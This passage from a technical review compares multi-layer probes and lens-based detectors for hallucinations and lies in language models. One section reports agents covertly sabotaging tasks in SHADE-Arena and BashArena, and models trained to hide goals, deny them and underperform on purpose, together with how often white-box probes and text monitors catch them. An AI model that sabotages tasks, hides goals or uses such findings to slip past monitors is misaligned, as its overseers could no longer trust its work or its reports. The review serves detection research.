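The vectors $k_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ are linear functions of the reduced state at layer $\ell$, $q$ is a linear function of the extra vector, and $d_k$ is the length of $q$. The weights $a_\ell$ are positive, add up to 1, and depend on the text, so CLAP could rely on a middle layer for one kind of question and a late layer for another. The encoder also contains nonlinear steps, so it could learn to detect a mismatch between layers.

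For Llama 7B, the detector has about 862,000 parameters with one encoder layer and 1.1 million with two. The matrix in the second step has 524,000 parameters, so all layers must share it for the totals to be this small. Suresh and colleagues justify treating the layers alike by arguing that residual connections keep the layers' outputs in the same space. But the direction that encodes a concept can rotate substantially with depth, so the 128 numbers may have to hold several versions of one signal.

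The main comparison uses the models' own answers to two sets of trivia questions and one set of reasoning questions. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, for detectors that Suresh and colleagues trained and tested on each model's most likely answers.

| Model | Linear probe, last layer | Neural network, last layer | Best attention head | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 77.7 | 77.2 | 64.0 | 78.1 |
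| Alpaca 7B | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 88.4 | 88.2 | 78.0 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 70.2 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 68.1 |

CLAP beat the better of the two last-layer probes by 0.1 to 1.6 points. The last layer is seldom the best one, so a probe on a well-chosen single layer might have done as well as CLAP. On Gemma 2B, a probe on one attention head, with the head chosen on validation data, did better than CLAP. On Llama 3.1 8B, a detector based on the uncertainty of the model's output probabilities scored 69.7% without access to internal states.

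Attention also did no better than plain concatenation on familiar data. On Llama 7B, a linear classifier on the concatenated states of all layers scored 83.1% and 87.1% on the two trivia datasets, compared with 82.0% and 86.6% for CLAP and 82.0% and 85.9% for a linear probe on the last layer. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over all layers gave only 77.4% and 82.9%, below the last layer alone.

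Lee and colleagues later ran CLAP from its official code on their own pairs of factual and hallucinated examples. CLAP's mean AUROC over three models and three datasets was 0.928, compared with 0.941 for a logistic probe on the middle layer, which requires no search for a good layer. Lee and colleagues were comparing CLAP with their own method and may have tuned it less thoroughly than its developers would have. Even so, the extra flexibility of attention over layers doesn't guarantee an improvement over one layer.

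### LayerMix and the mean shift

LayerMix is Lee and colleagues' name for the method described earlier, which averages five separate probes on the layers that did best in cross-validation. The table compares it with the alternatives on the same data.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| LayerMix, five layers | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen after the fact | 0.952 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
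| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| CLAP, all layers | 0.928 |

LayerMix may help more in practice than its gain of 0.002 over the best single layer suggests, because that layer was chosen after seeing the results. The gain over the middle layer is 0.013, which Lee and colleagues translate into 15% to 20% fewer false positives at 90% recall. Most of that gain comes from finding a good part of the network, since the best single layer is already 0.011 above the middle one.

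The same paper argues that a single "mean shift" dominates the hallucination signal. This is the direction $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ from the average factual state to the average hallucinated state at one layer. Scoring each text by its position along $\delta$ gave a mean AUROC of 0.834. When the team removed $\delta$ from the states and trained a new linear probe, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

The drop to chance looks like strong evidence, but it would occur however many directions carried the signal. For balanced classes, the gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights is

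$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\tfrac12-y)h\bigr]=\tfrac14(\mu_0-\mu_1)=-\tfrac14\delta.$$

Removing $\delta$ makes the two class means equal, so this gradient becomes zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, zero weights are then optimal, and the probe gives every text the same score.

If the scores are normally distributed, the mean shift's AUROC of 0.834 corresponds to an SNR of 1.37, and the full probe's 0.952 corresponds to 2.35. The mean shift alone therefore supplies a little under 60% of the full probe's SNR. The rest comes from weights on other directions, which can cancel noise as Fisher weights do between layers.

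Those weights are hard to estimate. A Fisher discriminant with a shrunken covariance matrix reached 0.920, about 73% of the way from 0.834 to 0.952. A logistic probe reached only 0.790 after the team rescaled the states to equal variance in every direction, which amplifies the low-variance directions.

Each layer of these models has about 4,000 dimensions, so concatenating five would give about 20,000. Training the five probes separately avoids fitting one probe to all 20,000 dimensions, which may be why a plain average did so well. However, Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples and don't claim that they hold for freely generated answers.

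### Networks that read layers and tokens

A detector can also read several tokens at every layer, so its input is a grid of states. For each model, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on states from the same six layers. In Qwen3.5-397B, which has 60 layers, these are layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54.

| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters for Qwen3.5-397B | How it combines the layers |
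|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | last token | 24,582 | averages six linear probes |
| MLPEnsemble | last token | 6,294,534 | averages six small neural networks |
| Early-fusion covariance (EFC) | final user and assistant turns | 3,178,881 | projects the concatenated states |
| Axial | final user and assistant turns | 7,347,969 | attends across tokens, then across layers |

The two ensembles train a separate probe for each layer, but all six probes use the same learning rate and stop at the same training step. The team picks the step with the lowest average validation loss across the probes, so an individual probe may stop earlier or later than is best for it. The ensembles average probabilities rather than logits, which limits the influence of a very confident layer. A logit of 4 becomes a probability of 0.98, and raising the logit to 10 adds less than 0.02.

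The EFC probe first scales each layer's state to a standard size and concatenates the six states at token $t$ into one vector $f_t$. A learned matrix $W$ then reduces this vector to 64 numbers, $g_t=W^\top f_t$. The probe computes how these numbers vary together over the $n$ tokens it reads:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top.$$

The detector shrinks $C$ slightly towards a multiple of the identity matrix, takes the matrix square root, and extracts 256 learned features. A linear classifier combines these with 64 averages from a second projection.

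The covariance $C$ can reveal differences that averages don't. Suppose one of the 64 numbers mainly reflects an early layer and another a late layer. If the two rise and fall together during a lie but vary independently during an honest answer, their averages may be the same in both cases while $C$ differs. But the EFC probe ignores token order, so it can't learn that one event has to come before another.

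The axial probe takes order into account. It reduces each of the $T\times6$ states to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer. Each of its four blocks then applies causal attention across tokens, and then attention across layers. The final score comes from an extra position in the layer sequence at the last token. The probe could, for example, learn to compare an early-layer state at one token with a late-layer state several tokens later.

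### Sabotage and unverbalised deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained all four probes on their own dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, and about three quarters come from existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The lies contradict something in the conversation or a well-known fact. Most of the transcripts come from simple or artificial settings, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning.

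The team then tested the probes on agents that use tools on long tasks. In SHADE-Arena, the agent has an ordinary main task, and in half of the 700 episodes it is also told to carry out a hidden side task. After every step, the team appends the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and runs the model once with the answer "No." and once with the answer "Yes." The step's score is the difference between the two probe scores. A language-model judge identifies the first step that serves the side task, and that step and all later ones count as sabotage.

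The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that reads the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, a similar test with 628 system-administration and programming tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap in recall at a 1% false-positive rate was much larger. On the same BashArena steps from Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 73% of sabotage steps and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%.

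On SHADE-Arena episodes from Kimi K3, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the EFC probe, catching 65.1% compared with 64.5%, although text monitors did worse in other comparisons. The team set every detector's threshold on the test data, so all the recall figures may be somewhat too high.

No type of probe was best in every case. The table shows the percentage of sabotage steps that each probe caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate, for four of the nine models.

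| Model | LinearEnsemble | MLPEnsemble | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

On Kimi K3, the EFC and axial probes caught about four times as many sabotage steps as the LinearEnsemble, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the LinearEnsemble did best. Part of the difference on Kimi K3 may come from the training settings, which were chosen on Qwen3.5-397B. With these settings, the MLPEnsemble had a validation AUROC of 0.917 on Kimi K3, compared with 0.946 under other settings. The settings don't explain the LinearEnsemble's low recall there, because they were the best of those tried for it.

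All four probes read the same six layers, and the main comparisons include no single-layer probe, so these results don't show that six layers are better than one. The EFC and axial probes also read more tokens than the ensembles, so even their lead on Kimi K3 may come from the extra tokens rather than from how they combine layers.

The closest figure for single layers comes from validation data of the same kind as the training data. On Qwen3.5-397B, the six linear probes had separate AUROCs that averaged 0.925, and the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998. The 0.925 is neither the AUROC of the six probes' averaged score nor that of the best layer.

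Three further tests concern lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one, the model gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then a hint leads it to change its answer. The EFC and axial probes consistently did better than the ensembles at recognising these changed answers as lies. In another, models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions. All four probes distinguished false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model.

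The last test uses eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked. The AUROC for this model rose to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

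In the hidden-goal test, the axial probe, a network with millions of parameters and access to six layers, hardly improved on a baseline computed from the model's output. The baseline is the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two possible answers to the follow-up question. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3%, slightly above the probe's 90.8%. At a 2% false-positive rate, the baseline caught a median of 39% of the lies and the probe 40%.

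### Dependence on any one layer

A joint detector may have access to ten layers but use only one. A developer can check this by replacing one layer's input with zeros and measuring how much worse the detector becomes. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, ran this test on detectors that read the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The detectors label each token's topic, such as legal or financial, so the test doesn't concern model failures.

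Some of the detectors read the raw states. Others read features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a state as a small number of active features out of 16,384. Mallagundla and Patel kept 150 of these features per layer, choosing either those with the largest total activation or those whose averages differed most between topics. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each detector lost without its most important layer. Accuracy is the number of tokens in both the predicted and true sets for a topic, divided by the number in either set.

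| Detector | Largest features | Features that differ by topic | Raw states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, recurrent network | 10.8 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 1B, convolutional network | 2.7 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 1B, transformer | 15.1 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 4B, recurrent network | 32.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4B, convolutional network | 7.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 4B, transformer | 10.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

With raw states, five of the six detectors lost less than 5 points. The recurrent network for the 4B model had the largest loss, 32.5 points, when layer 29 was removed. With features that differ by topic, the same network lost only 1.2 points, and its overlap with all layers present rose from 77.7% to 93.1%. How much a detector relies on one layer therefore depends on its input features and training as well as on the language model.

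These losses don't measure how much unique information a layer holds. Suppose two layers carry the same signal. A detector that reads only one of them fails completely when that layer is removed, even though it could be retrained to use the other. A detector that averages the two may lose nothing when either is removed. Redundant layers can therefore produce large or small losses, depending on how the detector uses them.

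The drops in score from knocking out different layers also can't be added together. For the recurrent network that relied on layer 29, the ten drops sum to 124.9 points, more than its whole score of 77.7. Knocking out pairs or groups of layers would show whether they can substitute for one another. Mallagundla and Patel also didn't train a detector on a single layer, so their results don't show that reading ten layers improves accuracy.

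The test is useful in practice for failure detectors, because a detector that depends heavily on one layer can stop working if that layer's signal changes, even though it also reads other layers.

### New domains and writing styles

Reading several layers might help most on unfamiliar data, because a layer that works well in one domain may work badly in another. Suresh and colleagues tested this on 20 combinations of training and test data from five question-answering datasets. They compared CLAP with separate linear probes at every layer, using different rules to choose among the probes. The table shows CLAP's gain as a percentage of the other method's AUROC.

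| Model | Over last layer | Over most accurate layer | Over most confident layer | Over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

The most accurate layer is the fairest single-layer baseline here, because Suresh and colleagues chose it on validation data from the training domain. CLAP outperformed that layer for four of the five models, with an average gain of 1.4% over all five, which would raise an AUROC of 70% by about one point. Choosing the most confident layer separately for each answer was a stronger baseline and beat CLAP on two models.

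The majority vote reduces each layer's probe score to a yes or a no, so a very high score counts no more than one barely above the probe's threshold. Comparing CLAP with the vote therefore doesn't show whether CLAP would beat the depth mean, a plain average of the layers' scores.

Detectors trained on several layers can perform close to chance when tested on a different kind of question. On Llama 7B, Suresh and colleagues trained detectors on trivia questions and tested them on questions about which country a city is in. CLAP had an AUROC of 57.4% after training on one trivia dataset and 55.8% after training on the other, while the best concatenated detectors reached 57.5% and 54.4%. The differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

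Lee and colleagues offer a possible reason for such failures. In their paired examples, the mean-shift directions from different datasets were at right angles. If the direction changes with the dataset at every depth, reading more layers on the same training data won't supply the direction needed for a new dataset, though training on more varied data might.

The FIBS experiments show the effect of data more clearly, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the six layers fixed while varying the training set. Increasing it from about 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the SHADE-Arena AUROC for all four probes on the three largest models. Ten of the 12 gains were 0.010 or less. The other two were on Kimi K3, where the axial probe gained 0.026 and the MLPEnsemble 0.175.

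The team also varied the number of families on Qwen3.5-397B while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed AUROC by at most 0.005. More families evidently helped when the training set was small, but with larger sets the number of transcripts mattered more than the number of families.

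No matching experiment varies the number of layers while keeping the data, tokens and probe type fixed. The strong results on sabotage may be largely due to the dataset, the follow-up questions or the size of the language models. A probe on one well-chosen layer, trained on all of FIBS, would be the natural control.

Probe performance also varies with the wording of the follow-up question. On BashArena with Kimi K3, the EFC and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 with each of three questions, while the ensembles ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. For this model, the probes that read more tokens were more accurate and less sensitive to wording. On Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, all four probes stayed above 0.80 with every question.

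All four designs can fail when the transcript format changes. The main SHADE-Arena results for the Nemotron models use transcripts without the agent's earlier reasoning. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept that reasoning in, the AUROC on Nemotron-3 Nano fell by 0.13 to 0.17 for every probe, to between 0.47 and 0.60. On Nemotron-3 Ultra it changed by less than 0.02. All the probes read six layers, so reading several layers did not prevent the drop on the smaller model. None of these tests covers a language model that developers have optimised against the monitor, which could behave quite differently.

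### Computation and storage

Reading more layers adds computation only in the detector. For Llama 7B, CLAP with two encoder layers uses about 40 million arithmetic operations per response, and a linear classifier on the concatenated states uses about 140,000. The language model uses roughly 14 billion operations per token, at two per parameter, so running CLAP on a whole response takes about 0.3% of the computation needed to process one token.

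If an axial probe let each of the $6T$ states in its grid attend to all the others, one block would compare $36T^2$ pairs. Attending along the grid's two directions separately reduces this to about $6T^2+36T$, which for 1,000 tokens is about 6 million pairs instead of 36 million. The EFC probe's computation grows only linearly with the number of tokens.

The follow-up questions probably add more computation than the extra layers. Computing a contrast score requires the language model to process the question and both possible answers after every step the agent takes. A single-layer probe with the same scoring method would need the same additional computation.

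Storage during training depends much more directly on the number of layers. A state with 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. For the 153,000 training transcripts in FIBS, storing one token per transcript takes 1.25 gigabytes at one layer and 7.5 gigabytes at six. Storing 100 tokens per transcript at six layers would take about 750 gigabytes. A developer can avoid this by recomputing the states when they are needed, but this requires more passes through the language model.

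Joint detectors also grow with the width of the language model. For Gemma 3 4B, Mallagundla and Patel's detectors received 25,600 numbers per token from ten layers of raw states and had between 7.6 and 20.7 million parameters. With 150 selected features per layer, the input shrank to 1,500 numbers and the detectors to between 1.4 and 3.6 million parameters, though computing those features takes another 3.84 million. With features chosen by topic, the recurrent network and the transformer came within 0.1 points of their raw-state versions on F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The convolutional network scored 2 points lower than its raw-state version.

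LayerMix avoids most of this overhead by selecting layers before it trains the final probes. Lee and colleagues report that scoring every layer on 5,000 examples takes about 30 seconds on one GPU, and training probes on the five selected layers takes another five seconds. Once deployed, LayerMix reads only those five layers.

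## Disagreement between layers as a sign of failure

A detector that averages layer scores ignores the order of the layers. Scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2 have the same mean as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1, although in the first case the evidence of a failure appears only in the second half of the network. Several methods instead use changes across layers, assuming that a model is more likely to be wrong if its prediction changes late or its states vary widely across layers.

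### Settling depth

A lens gives a next-token prediction at every layer, so it shows when the model's guess stops changing. Let $\hat v_\ell$ be the top guess at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the settling layer as

$$\ell^\star=\min\{\ell:\ \hat v_j=\hat v_{L-1}\ \text{for all } j\ge\ell\}$$

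and the settling depth as $\ell^\star/(L-1)$, which runs from 0 to 1.

Riccio and Maturo use a smoother measure, which they call resolution depth. It depends on the surprisal $s_i$ at each layer, the negative log-probability that the lens gives to the word that actually occurs. With the layers numbered as above, the formula is

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}|s_i-s_{i-1}|},\qquad v_i=\frac{i-\tfrac12}{L-1}.$$

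This is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more.

Suppose a five-layer model has to name the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". An invented lens trajectory might look like this:

| Layer | Top guess | Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Surprisal of "Sydney" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 1 | Sydney | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 |
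| 2 | Canberra | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 3 | Sydney | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | Sydney | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

"Sydney" is already the top guess at layer 1, but layer 2 overturns it, so the settling layer is 3 and the settling depth is 0.75. The surprisal changes by 2, 1, 2 and 0 bits, so the resolution depth is

$$D=\frac{2(0.125)+1(0.375)+2(0.625)+0(0.875)}{5}=0.375.$$

The model settles on its answer late by one measure and fairly early by the other, but neither measure shows whether that answer is right. If we swapped the two cities throughout the table, both values would stay the same, but the model's final answer would be correct.

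*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens whose predictions come close to the final distribution only in the deepest layers, and interprets a high share as a sign of extended computation. On this interpretation, predictions would settle late even when the model eventually answers a hard question correctly.

In some failures, the layer-wise readouts stabilize before the output. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), web agents sometimes tried to use a page element that did not exist. By layers 21 to 27, the logit lens showed a stable set of plausible labels for these elements, such as "Search" and "Find". A detector that relies on disagreement between the last layers could miss such cases.

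Layers can also disagree when the model has not failed. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model instructed to lie, at the fixed template tokens just before the answer. The intermediate and late layers showed candidate lies, and only the final layer switched to the correct next template token. But many tokens showed similar behaviour when the model was trying to tell the truth.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a clearer contrast when it studied instructions not to use a particular word. The lens probability of the forbidden word stayed near zero up to layer 21 of a 28-layer model. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but when it disobeyed, the probability kept rising. The two cases separate only in the last few layers, and the final probability already shows whether the model is about to use the word, so the trajectory may be more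 useful for explaining the failure than for detecting it.

The lens can also create or hide disagreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens decodes intermediate states as if they were already in the format the output layer uses. An early layer may therefore seem to disagree with the last one only because the lens decodes it incorrectly. A tuned lens reduces this problem, but it is trained to match the final prediction. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite an observation that such lenses can "skip ahead" past the intermediate content, which would make layers seem to agree too early.

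### Layer contrast: changing the answer or flagging it

A layer contrast compares the lens distributions at two depths directly. For a token $v$, an early layer $e$ and the final layer, it is

$$c_e(v)=\log_2\frac{q_{L-1}(v)}{q_e(v)}.$$

A positive value means that the token has become more likely between the two layers. Which answer the contrast favours depends on the early layer we choose. In the example, the contrast with layer 1 is 1 bit for "Sydney" and 2 bits for "Canberra", so it favours the correct answer. The contrast with layer 2 is 2 bits for "Sydney" and −1 bit for "Canberra", so it favours the wrong one.

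The best-known use of layer contrast is *DoLa* (2023), a decoding method that aims to make a model's answers more factual by using the difference between layers to change which token the model produces. SLED, a later method, also uses layer contrasts during decoding.

A decoding method succeeds if the model gives more correct answers, while a detector succeeds if it scores wrong answers higher than right ones, without changing them. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other. If a contrast raised the probability of the correct token by the same amount on every question, it would fix some wrong answers where the choice was close, but the size of the contrast would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Results for *DoLa* are therefore not evidence about detection. Similarly, the earlier gain from switching off GPT-J's late layers did not show that anyone could identify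 its wrong answers.

### Dispersion of internal states

Chain-of-Embeddings, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, measures disagreement directly from the layers' states, without a lens. It tracks the distance and angle between each layer's state and the next, and assumes that correct answers go with larger distances and smaller angles.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* that this assumption does not hold across models. On science questions, one version of the score had an AUROC of 65% for Llama-3.2-3B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the relation between the score and correctness reversed between two models of the same family.

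Their own method, SIVR, assumes only that uncertainty shows up somehow in the spread of the states across layers, and learns the pattern from labelled answers. One of its measures is the circular variance,

$$c=1-\Bigl\lVert\frac1m\sum_{\ell}\frac{h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\Bigr\rVert,$$

where $m$ is the number of states, including the embedding. It is 0 if all the states point the same way and grows as their directions diverge. The squared length of the average direction equals the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of layers, so the measure includes distant layers as well as neighbours. It is also above 0 for every ordinary text, because new updates keep turning the state. Five states built up from equal perpendicular updates have a circular variance of 0.13, so a detector has to recognise departures from the usual spread.

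The other measure is the generalised variance, the logarithm of the determinant of the states' covariance matrix. It also responds to changes in length. SIVR adds the entropy of the model's output distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A small transformer then takes as input these three numbers for every token of the answer, together with a compressed version of the states.

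Srey and colleagues tested SIVR on twelve datasets of statements and questions with Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Its average AUROC was 79.5%, compared with 76.4% for the strongest baseline, TAD, which uses attention weights and token probabilities. At a threshold that catches 95% of the errors, SIVR would also flag 57% of the correct answers and TAD would flag 65%, so neither is close to usable at that recall.

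These averages do not isolate the effect of dispersion. The table shows how results on Ministral-8B changed with different inputs. The middle column averages all twelve datasets, and the last column gives results on seven question-answering datasets for detectors trained on other data.

| Input to the detector | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Two dispersion measures | 71.3 | not reported |
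| Dispersion and output entropy | 76.3 | 60.6 |
| Internal states | 75.5 | 49.4 |
| Full SIVR | 78.1 | 58.7 |

Dispersion alone helps detect failures, but less well than the states do. Adding output entropy improves detection by 5 points. On unfamiliar data, the detector that uses the states falls to chance, while the one that uses dispersion and entropy stays above it. Srey and colleagues suggest this is because the states contain more task-specific detail, which a detector can overfit. But the ablation doesn't test entropy alone, so we can't tell how much of the robustness comes from disagreement between layers.

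Guo and colleagues compared HalluTracer with five detectors, including a version of SIVR adapted to read the model before it starts its answer. HalluTracer led this version by 0.3 to 6.0 points in all but one condition. The comparison does not fully test SIVR, because the adapted version cannot track dispersion over the tokens of the answer.

### Layer-wise information deficiency

*Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* asks how much a passage of text helps the model at each layer. The method gives the model a question with and without the passage, and uses the logit lens to measure how predictable the question's own tokens are. If $H_\ell(Q\mid C)$ is the average surprisal of these tokens at layer $\ell$ with the passage $C$, and $H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)$ is the average without it, then

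$$I_\ell=H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(Q\mid C),\qquad \mathcal{L}I=\sum_\ell I_\ell.$$

A low total suggests that the passage does not contain the answer to the question. The method needs no training, and because questions are short, the second run adds only 1% to 16% to the computation.

The total equals the number of layers times the average of $I_\ell$, so, like the depth mean, it measures an overall level and contains no differences between layers. The paper describes it as tracking information across layers, but reversing the order of the layers would leave it unchanged.

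The main experiments use Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters to tell answerable from unanswerable questions in three datasets. The paper reports better detection than baselines such as semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. But a model can decline to answer an unanswerable question, so detecting such questions is not the same as detecting failures. A smaller comparison on 100 examples comes closer to testing failure detection. When the prompt also asked whether the model was certain, the average total was about 0.5 for correct responses and close to zero for incorrect ones, but these averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

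The totals also depend on the instruction in the prompt. With "Is this question answerable?", they averaged 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. With "Do you like your answer?", the averages were 0.161 and −0.023. Without an instruction, the totals were around −4 to −5, as if the passage had made the question harder to predict. This could partly reflect errors in how the logit lens decodes intermediate states.

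The paper also compares the sum over all layers with probes on single layers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the sum was right 74.8% of the time and a last-layer probe 51.8%. On Natural Questions, the accuracies were 55.9% and 55.2%. A first-layer probe was right 26.1% of the time on SQuAD and 17.0% on Natural Questions. If this was a yes-or-no task, reversing that probe's answers would have given 73.9% and 83.0%, so something may have been wrong with the baseline. The comparison also didn't include a probe on a middle layer, where readouts are often best.

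### Adding the path to the depth mean

These studies show that measures of change or spread can separate failures from non-failures. A developer who already has the depth mean needs to know whether such measures add anything to it. Guo and colleagues tested this directly in an ablation on HalluTracer, using the same 18 conditions as their comparison of weights. They added four statistics of the score trajectory to the depth mean:

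- the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores against depth
- the average score in the late layers minus the average in the middle layers
- the total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring layers
- the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest

They also trained a classifier on a larger set of inputs: every layer's score, every change in score between neighbouring layers, and six summary statistics, or 69 numbers for a 32-layer model. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to the depth mean, in percentage points, over the six models.

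| Dataset | Four statistics added | Larger feature set |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | −0.1 to +0.6 | −1.0 to +0.4 |
| TrueFalse | +0.1 to +0.2 | −0.3 to +0.2 |
| HELM | −0.2 to +0.3 | −0.3 to +0.2 |

The four statistics raised AUROC by about 0.1 points on average. The largest gain, 0.6 points, was for Qwen2.5-32B on HaluEval2, where HalluTracer's own AUROC varied between test parts with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The larger feature set lowered AUROC in ten conditions and raised it in seven. Most of its additional inputs added weights to estimate but no new information, because a linear classifier that has the scores at two layers can already compute the change between them.

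A further set of 13 features included statistics that split each change into two parts. One part is the change in score from applying the same probe to the next layer, and the other is the change from then switching to the next layer's own probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five statistics of this kind had AUROCs of 82.3%, 96.7% and 86.0% on the three datasets, 0.6 to 2.8 points below the depth mean. However, these statistics may still measure the level, so their AUROCs may not show that changes alone are almost as informative as levels. The probes read attention heads, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe for one head to work on a head in the next layer. If its score there is mostly noise, subtracting the original score from it leaves roughly the original score with its sign reversed.

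### Why subtracting layers loses the signal

In the random-intercept model, all of an example's scores share an offset, which limits how much averaging can help. Subtracting one layer's score from another removes this offset completely, but it also removes whatever part of the class gap the two layers have in common.

Suppose two layers have class gaps of 1.0 and 1.1, a within-class variance of 1 and a within-class correlation of 0.6. Their average has a gap of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so its SNR is 1.17. Their difference has the same standard deviation but a gap of only 0.1, which gives an SNR of 0.11. If the gaps were 0.2 and 1.9 instead, the average would still have an SNR of 1.17 and the difference would have an SNR of 1.90, the same as the second layer alone.

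Guo and colleagues derive the general result for the slope. Let $\rho$ be the total rise or fall of a straight line fitted to the class gap across the network, divided by the average gap. With the offset penalty $\gamma$ and $m$ layers, the random-intercept model gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(\text{slope})}{\mathrm{SNR}(\text{depth mean})}=\frac{\rho\gamma}{\sqrt{12}}\sqrt{1-\frac1{m^2}}.$$

A large shared offset favours the slope, while a class gap that hardly changes with depth favours the mean. As the earlier comparison of score correlations showed, this formula predicts too high a ratio on real data because the noise drifts from layer to layer. The measured values still follow $\rho$:

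| Dataset | $\rho$ | Measured SNR of slope relative to depth mean |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| HaluEval2 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| TrueFalse | 1.09 to 1.98 | 0.82 to 1.02 |

On HELM, the slope adds little to the depth mean because the gap between the classes is nearly constant with depth. On TrueFalse, the gap changes steeply, and the slope separates the classes almost as well as the mean does. The slope still adds little to the mean there because, as the Fisher ratio showed, differences between layers largely overlap with the mean. The mean also has an AUROC of at least 95% on TrueFalse, which leaves little room for improvement.

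Total variation and range also ignore the direction of change. If all scores move further from zero with depth, a confidently true statement and a confidently false one both have a large range. Random noise adds to the total variation at every step, regardless of the example's class.

### What a lens could still add

The HalluTracer ablation covers only the scores of trained probes at one token position. These probes were all trained on the same labelled statements, so they may rely on the same shortcuts, and changes between their scores cannot reveal what every probe missed. A lens needs no failure labels and shows which tokens are the leading candidates for the answer, so it may detect some failures that the probes were never trained to recognise.

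*TriLens* (2026) builds a hallucination detector from this kind of signal. At each layer, it applies the logit lens separately to the residual stream, the attention output and the multilayer perceptron output, then computes the entropy of each resulting distribution. A 32-layer model therefore gives 96 entropies per token. These could show, for example, that the distribution from attention is concentrated on one answer while the distribution from the residual stream is still spread over several.

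The SIVR ablation gives some indirect support, since output entropy improved on dispersion alone. But that entropy comes from the final layer, so the ablation shows that reading the output distribution is useful and does not show that tracking it across layers helps. The slope result also suggests caution about lenses, because if right and wrong answers differ in entropy by a similar amount at every layer, subtracting one layer from another will remove that difference too.

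A stricter test could follow Riccio and Maturo's work on reading times. They asked whether resolution depth improves predictions on new data when added to a model that already includes final-layer surprisal and entropy, the total amount of change and the best single layer. They also repeated the analysis with the layers in random order to check that their order was informative. A test for failure detection would also have to control for the depth mean of trained probes.

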